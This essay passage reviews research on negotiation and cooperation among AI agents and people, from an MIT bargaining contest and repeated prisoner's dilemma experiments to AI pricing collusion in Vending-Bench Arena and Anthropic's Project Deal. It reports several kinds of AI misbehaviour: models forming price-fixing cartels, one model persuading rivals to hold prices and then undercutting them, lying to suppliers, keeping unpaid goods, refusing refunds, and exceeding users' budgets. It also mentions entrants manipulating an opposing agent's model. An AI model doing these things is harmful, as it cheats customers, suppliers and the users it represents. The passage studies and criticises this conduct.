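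GPT-4.5 rated every set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth (friendliness and empathy) and for dominance (assertiveness and firmness). The table shows the researchers' regression estimates of the effect of a 50-point higher rating. An asterisk marks statistically significant effects.

| Exercise | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, deals only |
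|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair (dollars) | +3* | −1 | +3* | +4* |
| Employment (points) | +112* | −33* | +26 | +28* |
| Rental (points) | +226* | −90* | −17 | +10 |

Warm agents did better because they reached more deals, even though their terms were slightly worse. In the rental exercise, agents reached a deal 63% of the time. A deal was worth about 2,700 points on average and failing to reach one was worth only 500, so a few extra deals made up for many conceded points. Warmth would have helped less if the agents had had better alternatives to a deal.

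Dominant agents got better prices for the chair but no clear benefit in the rental exercise. In their regressions, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of dominance on the rate of deals in any of the three final exercises, although they write that dominance tends to cause talks to fail. Dominance did go with longer conversations, and long conversations were more likely to end without a deal.

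Warmth and dominance together explain about 1% or less of the variation between individual negotiations, but the effect of warmth adds up over hundreds of them. An extra 226 points is slightly more than the standard deviation of the agents' average scores in the rental exercise (208).

Warmth was not randomly assigned, so people who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways. After seeing the results of a preliminary round, entrants made their agents less warm and more dominant on average. Like many of Axelrod's entrants, they seem to have overestimated the value of being tough.

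### Preparation and pressure

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two agents with different instructions. "The Art of the Deal" was told to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Opponents often walked away from it, so it struggled to claim value. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport and listen closely, then use what it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It reached deals, claimed value and left its opponents satisfied.

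The overall winner, NegoMate, prepared at length before each negotiation by identifying its goals, ranking the issues, setting a limit at which it would walk away and considering what the other side might want. Textbooks recommend the same preparation, but few people would do it thoroughly almost 400 times for each exercise. NegoMate also hid its reasoning from its opponents. Some entrants tried to manipulate the model behind the opposing agent. One of them claimed a great deal of value this way, but its opponents' dissatisfaction lowered its overall ranking.

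All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model even by 2025 standards, and some of its bargaining was poor. Vaccaro and colleagues print one negotiation in which an agent called Mr. Nice Guy asked $100 for the chair. The buyer mentioned a similar one for $120 and asked for a price closer to that. Mr. Nice Guy offered $90 and eventually accepted $80. A stronger model might not have made this mistake, so the results may not carry over to better negotiators.

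Aggression worked in a different kind of bargaining game with several players. In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared people, language models and specially built Bayesian agents. The Bayesian agents gained the most, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals. A rejection may have hurt them less than a failed negotiation hurt the agents in the MIT contest.

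### When one side has a better model

In the MIT contest, every agent used the same model. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models bargain over the prices of electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer had a budget, and only the seller knew the wholesale cost. To estimate what a weak model costs its user, the researchers took 39 negotiations in which all the pairings they compared had reached a deal. They used the prices agreed by two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as a baseline, then replaced one copy with a weaker model:

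| Weaker model | As buyer | As seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Paid 2% more | Received 14% less |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Paid 2% more | Received 8% less |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Paid 1% more | Received 7% less |

The seller's model mattered more in the full set of results as well. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, changing the buyer's model moved the average discount by at most 2.6 percentage points. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points.

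The figures for sellers are losses of revenue, and the percentage loss of profit would be much larger. If a seller's costs are 80% of the baseline price, receiving 14% less reduces profit by about 70%. The average price was about $1.4 million, so expensive property must have dominated these percentages, and they are weak evidence of what someone buying a phone would lose.

GPT-4o-mini had the highest profit per sale but closed relatively few deals, so it earned less in total than GPT-4.1, which balanced profit per sale with the number of deals it closed.

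Some agents also failed to follow their users' instructions. Qwen2.5 7B went over the buyer's budget in about 12% of cases and GPT-3.5 in about 6%, compared with less than 3% for the stronger models. Agents with generous budgets bargained less hard. Some revealed their budget when the seller asked, then paid more than the retail price.

These models are now old, but the choice of model still mattered in 2026. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which simulates a supply chain, more capable models captured more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that were worse for them than no deal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations between five frontier models. The stronger models did about equally well at every price level, while the weaker models did better only on expensive items, where there was more room for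 a deal that suited both sides.

Models still have trouble with trades like the one between the employer and the candidate. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told agents what the other side valued. The agents understood this early, but often made concessions without getting something they valued more in return. The final deal depended heavily on the opening offers. When agents had to spell out each trade before proposing it, their individual moves looked more strategic, but the final deals were no more efficient.

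*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that agents trained to increase their own gains bargained better but less honestly. When the researchers trained buyers and sellers together, the agents became aggressive, outcomes favoured sellers, and the two sides' combined gains were lower than those of untrained agents.

### Is a warm negotiator a nice one?

Vaccaro and colleagues say their findings "strongly support" Axelrod's work, in which nice programs did best. The results are similar in that both warm agents and nice programs avoided conflicts that would have badly hurt both sides. Warm agents also did well without outscoring their opponents, which fits Axelrod's advice not to be envious. In the rental exercise, each extra point of warmth added about 4.5 points to an agent's own score and 6.5 to its opponent's.

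Axelrod judged niceness by a program's moves, whereas the MIT researchers judged warmth by an agent's instructions. A warm agent could therefore still bargain hard, as Therapist 2.0 did.

The reasons for success differ too. Tit for tat depends on repeated meetings, but the MIT agents negotiated each deal once and carried nothing over to the next, so the contest couldn't test whether reciprocity works in a long relationship. An agent's main protection against a greedy opponent was to walk away, which is weak protection for a side without good alternatives. Jared Curhan, the contest's senior researcher, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that a side with very poor alternatives may keep negotiating even if the other side treats it coldly, so warmth may matter less.

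Axelrod counted clarity among tit for tat's strengths, but it can help or hurt a negotiator. A negotiator that makes its priorities clear may help the other side find a trade. In Zhu and colleagues' study, however, buyers who revealed their budgets to sellers paid more.

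## Do the lessons hold for people and for deployed AI agents?

Economists have run many experiments in which people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma for money, and a random draw after each round decides whether the same pair plays again. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 studies of repeated and single-round games. In these studies, 2,415 people made 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and the probability of another round.

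### Experience changes how people play

The earliest results were discouraging. In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan raised the chance of another round from about 10% to about 90%, but first-round cooperation rose only from 19% to 36%. Their subjects played each version of the game once, against a program, and only the best player won a prize.

The newer studies let people learn by playing many matches. Dal Bó and Fréchette used data from these studies to estimate how people would have played with Roth and Murnighan's payoffs. The table shows cooperation in the first round of a match.

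| | 10.5% chance of another round | 50% | 89.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan, 1978 | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Estimate, first match | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Estimate, seventh match | 30% | 49% | 69% |
| Estimate, fifteenth match | 20% | 50% | 81% |

Beginners hardly respond to the probability that a match will continue for another round. With practice, people cooperate more when that probability is high than when it is low, and this difference lasts until the final round of a match.

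In theory with the usual payoffs, two players using grim, which never forgives a defection, are in equilibrium if the probability of another round, w, is at least 1/2. For tit for tat, w must be at least 2/3. By the seventh match, 49% of people cooperated in the first round when cooperation could be an equilibrium, and 14% when it couldn't. Dal Bó and Fréchette had already found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that when cooperation can't be an equilibrium, it falls to low levels as people gain experience.

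But that 49% is an average of very different results. In one treatment, with w at 0.875 and little to gain from defecting, 86% cooperated. In another, with w at 0.75, almost nobody did, although cooperation was an equilibrium there too.

The difference lies mostly in what a cooperator loses if the other player defects. Suppose you will play either grim or always defect, and you expect the other player to do one or the other. With the usual payoffs and w = 0.75, a match lasts four rounds on average, so your expected scores are:

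| You play | The other plays grim | The other always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Grim | 12 | 3 |
| Always defect | 8 | 4 |

Grim gains 4 points if the other player also uses it and loses 1 if they don't, so it is the better choice if you think the chance of meeting another grim player is more than 20%. This threshold falls sharply as w rises, from 100% at w = 0.5 to 50% at w = 0.6 and about 6% at w = 0.9.

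By the same calculation, the required confidence was about 5% in the treatment with 86% cooperation and 80% in the treatment with almost no cooperation, where a lone cooperator lost eight times what mutual cooperation would have gained. Across the studies, people cooperated at high rates only when the required confidence was well below one half.

People also learn from whoever they happen to meet. Someone whose last opponent opened with cooperation was 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of the next match, usually against a different person. If the previous match had run ten rounds longer, that likelihood rose by about six points. Two groups playing the same game could therefore come to cooperate at different rates because of their early matches, just as an evolutionary tournament can end differently depending on its starting mix of programs.

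### The strategies people choose

Axelrod collected strategies that people had designed to win. In a 2015 experiment, Dal Bó and Fréchette asked ordinary subjects to specify the strategy they wanted to use. The table gives the share who chose each of the three most common strategies. With payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation earns 3 and mutual defection 1, a lone defector got about 3.2 and a lone cooperator about −0.1 under "weak" temptation. Under "strong" temptation, they got about 8.1 and −2.7.

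| Chance of another round | Temptation | Always defect | Grim | Tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Weak | 25% | 36% | 19% |
| 50% | Strong | 53% | 6% | 5% |
| 75% | Weak | 12% | 35% | 30% |
| 75% | Strong | 47% | 10% | 10% |
| 90% | Strong | 14% | 17% | 39% |
| 95% | Strong | 22% | 6% | 25% |

When the temptation to defect is strong, cooperation can be an equilibrium once w reaches 0.72, but at 0.75 nearly half the subjects still always defected. At 0.9, far fewer did. The last row comes from a small group that played few matches, so its apparent return to defection may mean little.

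These three strategies account for most of the play in 15 of the 17 treatments for which researchers have worked out people's strategies. Very few people cooperate unconditionally, and win-stay lose-shift, which did well in some simulations, is rare.

The evidence on how forgiving people are is less clear. Grim and tit for tat make the same moves as long as both players cooperate, so researchers who infer strategies from moves can easily confuse them. Using this method on an earlier experiment with weak temptation and w = 0.75, researchers estimated that 55% of people played tit for tat and 2% played grim. When people stated their strategies under the same conditions, 30% chose tit for tat and 35% chose grim. The laboratory evidence supports Axelrod's claims that retaliation is common and that the future has to matter, but it doesn't show that people usually forgive.

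### Soldiers and animals

Axelrod's best-known case outside the laboratory was the "live and let live" system of the First World War, which he took from the sociologist Tony Ashworth's history of trench warfare. The same units faced each other for weeks, held their fire as long as the other side did, and retaliated if it didn't. Axelrod assumed that each side would still have preferred to weaken the other, which makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma.

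The statistician Andrew Gelman disputed that assumption in 2008. He argued that a soldier who shot at the enemy gained little from it personally and drew return fire. If holding fire was already the safest choice, soldiers had no temptation to shoot, and tit for tat isn't needed to explain the quiet. Gelman's objection is strong for individual soldiers but weaker for battalions, which might later have to attack the men they had spared. The generals wanted the shooting to continue. By Axelrod's own account, they ended many truces by ordering raids, because prisoners or casualties would prove that the men had fought.

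Clear cases of tit for tat among animals have also proved scarce. In 1987 Manfred Milinski used mirrors to give sticklebacks a companion that seemed either to approach a predator with them or to hang back, and the fish went closer when the companion seemed to come along. Critics replied that the fish might just prefer to stay near company. David Stephens and colleagues reported in 2002 that blue jays kept cooperating only if their partner reciprocated and their food built up over several rounds before they could eat it. The biologist Peter Hammerstein argued in 2003 that decades of searching had turned up few convincing examples. Besides meeting the same partner repeatedly, an animal has to keep track of what that partner did and value a later meal enough to give up one now.

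### What changes when agents leave the tournament

Software can easily store a partner's moves. But AI agents that buy, sell or work for people operate under conditions that differ in other ways from those in Axelrod's tournaments.

| Condition | Axelrod's tournaments | Deployed agents |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated dealings | Dozens or hundreds of rounds with one opponent | Anything from a single sale to years of daily pricing |
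| Recognisable partners | One opponent per match, whose moves were all visible | Often pseudonyms or new accounts |
| Freedom to leave | None | Usual for buyers, harder for rivals in the same market |
| Copies on several sides | Each program met itself once | One model may act for many buyers and sellers |
| Inspectable code | No | Sometimes, though the code may reveal little about a neural network's behaviour |
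| Control by an owner | None once the contest began | The owner can change the model or its instructions at any time |
| Outsiders who bear the cost | None | Customers, suppliers and competitors |

Retaliation works only when the same parties deal with each other repeatedly and can recognise each other. If an agent can cheat and return under another name, the victim can't hold the cheating against it in later dealings, so w is effectively zero for that pair. The freedom to leave can replace retaliation, as in the MIT negotiation contest, but only for a side that has a better alternative.

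Copies of the same AI model can cooperate more easily, since agents with the same habits tend to settle on the same plan. They don't need recognition codes like the Southampton team's if they can identify each other from the way they write. Whether this cooperation is good depends on whom the agents represent. A buyer and a seller who each use a copy of the same model have opposing interests, and neither has agreed to let the copies favour each other.

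An owner who can change an agent can correct a harmful strategy, but the agent's record becomes less informative because next month's version may behave differently. The owner's power to change the agent also weakens commitments. Press and Dyson's extortioner profits only if its opponent believes its strategy is fixed, and an owner who is losing money can always change that strategy.

Visible code would help an agent show that its commitment is real, but in simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, cooperation appeared only above a certain level of transparency. The biggest difference from the prisoner's dilemma is the effect of outsiders, because everyone who matters in that game is a player.

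### When cooperation means higher prices

A price war is a social dilemma for sellers, but it benefits their customers. In a simulated vending contest from July 2026, three AI models bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the other two to charge at least $2.15, then lowered its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026).

To see why it was tempted, suppose that 90 customers a day buy from the cheapest machine and divide evenly if the prices are equal. At $2.15, each of the three sellers makes 30 × $0.65 = $19.50 a day. If one charges $2.14 while the others keep their promise, it makes 90 × $0.64 = $57.60 and they make nothing. If they match the cut, each makes $19.20, and any of them could then gain by charging $2.13. The undercutting can continue almost to the $1.50 cost, where all three make next to nothing.

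If the sellers respond to any price cut with a lasting price war, keeping the agreement is worthwhile as long as the chance of another day is at least about two-thirds. Machines that stay on the same street for a year easily meet that condition. Theory therefore allows a stable cartel but doesn't predict one, and Sol defected at once.

Sol's defection was better for the customers. They would pay $58.50 a day more than the drinks cost under the agreement, but only 90 cents a day more at $1.51. A benchmark that counted only the sellers' payoffs would give the cartel a perfect cooperation score.

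Sellers can reach this result without discussing prices. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues published simulations in which simple algorithms learned to set prices by trial and error. The algorithms couldn't communicate and had no instructions to collude, but they typically captured between 70% and 90% of the extra profit a perfect cartel would make. When the researchers forced one algorithm to cut its price, the other cut too, and both then gradually returned to the high price. The algorithms had learned on their own the combination of retaliation and forgiveness that Axelrod identified. Learning it took them hundreds of thousands of rounds, far more than would be practical for a real shop.

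Language models begin with much more knowledge. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found in 2024 that agents running on GPT-4 quickly reached high prices in a similar market, although their instructions didn't mention collusion. Small changes in the wording of those instructions affected how high prices went, and the agents' plans suggested that they avoided cutting prices partly to prevent a price war.

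Stephanie Assad and colleagues found evidence in a real market too, by studying German petrol stations as pricing software spread. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs had softened competition. If the software had only estimated demand better, it should also have helped a lone adopter. But the researchers inferred adoption from changes in how stations set prices, and they couldn't see how the software worked.

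### A year of running a vending machine

The $2.14 episode comes from Vending-Bench Arena, a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs. In the single-player version, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending business for a year and is scored on the money in its account at the end. In the arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email one another. In the July runs they used pseudonyms in these emails, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

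Agents coordinated prices in the arena throughout the first half of 2026. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, as Futurism reported. In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 still joined cartels, but less than earlier models had. This decline reversed with Claude Fable 5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that it was the only one of three competing models to propose fixing prices, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. It also planned to make a competitor a wholesale customer that depended on it for supplies.

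The newest results again point the other way. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered and rejected collusion about thirty times in four games and never took part. Neither of its opponents colluded.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the arena |
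|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

All three earned less with rivals next door. The difference gives only a rough idea of what a cartel might hope to win back, because a machine with no competitors also has all the customers to itself.

Some press reports made collusion look more profitable than the evidence allows. Andon Labs lists Opus 5's record balance of $11,182 as its average in the single-player test, where it had no rival to collude with. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) instead attributes the balance to a year of competitive operation, and Vending Times gives the same figure for the contest with Sol and Kimi K3. Opus 5.5 had no rivals in the single-player test either, so its lower score there can't result from refusing to join cartels.

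The new models avoided collusion but were still dishonest. Opus 5.5 told a new supplier that its current one charged $1.00 for a soda, when it was paying $1.35, and the new supplier matched the false price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most of its customers' refund requests. A measure of how the three sellers treated each other would have missed most of this, because most of the victims were suppliers and customers.

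Four or six games are too few to estimate how often a model colludes, and the opponents changed along with the model. The contrast between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is still hard to attribute to chance, since Opus 5 colluded at every opportunity and Opus 5.5 repeatedly considered it and declined. The contrast shows how quickly a developer can change this behaviour between versions, but Opus 5.5 might still collude in a real business, where it might have other instructions and less reason to suspect a test.

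### Agents that trade for their owners

No real person gained or lost anything in the vending simulation, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market with real goods. In December 2025, the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee got a Claude agent with a budget of $100. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the office's Slack without asking the employees for approval. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, including one in which an agent bought an employee a snowboard identical to the one he already had. The employees met afterwards to exchange the goods.

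Anthropic also ran three copies of the market, and the deals in those copies didn't count. In two of the four markets, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each employee had a 50% chance of getting an agent that used the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Because Anthropic assigned the models at random in those two markets, the comparison between them is cleaner than most in this field.

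Employees with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large because the median price was $12. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, and Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

The employees didn't notice the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. People who can't tell that their agent bargained badly have no reason to replace it, so being able to change agents protects them less than it seems to.

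Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also asked for about $26 more, and once Anthropic allowed for the asking price, the remaining effect wasn't statistically significant. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. Instructions did have measurable effects in the MIT contest, but its 180,000 negotiations made effects easier to detect.

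The employees worked together, would have to meet to hand over the goods, and could afford to lose a few dollars. One asked Claude to be nice because the other traders were his coworkers. A market of strangers, or of companies that build agents to exploit other agents, would put more pressure on the same models.

Microsoft researchers studied a larger and more impersonal market in November 2025 with a simulation called Magentic Marketplace, in which 100 customer agents ordered from 300 business agents. The best models got customers close to the best possible result when a search gave them the right options, but did much worse when they had more offers to sort through. All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made answering quickly 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as making a better offer.

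Customers can punish a bad seller by going elsewhere, an option tournament players never had, but this works only if they compare offers. If customers take the first offer they get, sellers could keep prices high without colluding.

### Are simple games the right model?

A sceptic could say that the prisoner's dilemma leaves out most of what decided these outcomes. In Anthropic's market, the main factors were which model a person had and what price the owner had asked for. The game includes neither of these, and it has no place for invented supplier quotes or a customer agent that stops looking after one offer. Even in the laboratory, where people play exactly the game in the theory, knowing that cooperation is an equilibrium is little help in predicting how many will cooperate.

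The sceptic is right that simple games don't predict how often a particular agent will cooperate. Nobody could have used Axelrod's results to predict that Opus 5 would join six cartels out of six and its successor none. Simple games are useful because they isolate causes that also operate in other settings. A seller who undercuts an agreed price of $2.15 by one cent faces the same temptation as a player who defects in the prisoner's dilemma. Calvano's algorithms kept prices high by retaliating against price cuts and then forgiving them. When the payoffs or the chance of another round change, experienced human players adjust in the direction the theory predicts.

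The two positions concern different questions, so they conflict less than they appear to. A regulator deciding whether to let competing sellers see each other's prices instantly can learn from the repeated game that faster detection makes undercutting less profitable, and so makes a cartel easier to sustain. A company deciding whether to let a particular agent set its prices needs tests of that agent under its own instructions, which should measure what customers and suppliers lose as well as what the agents earn.
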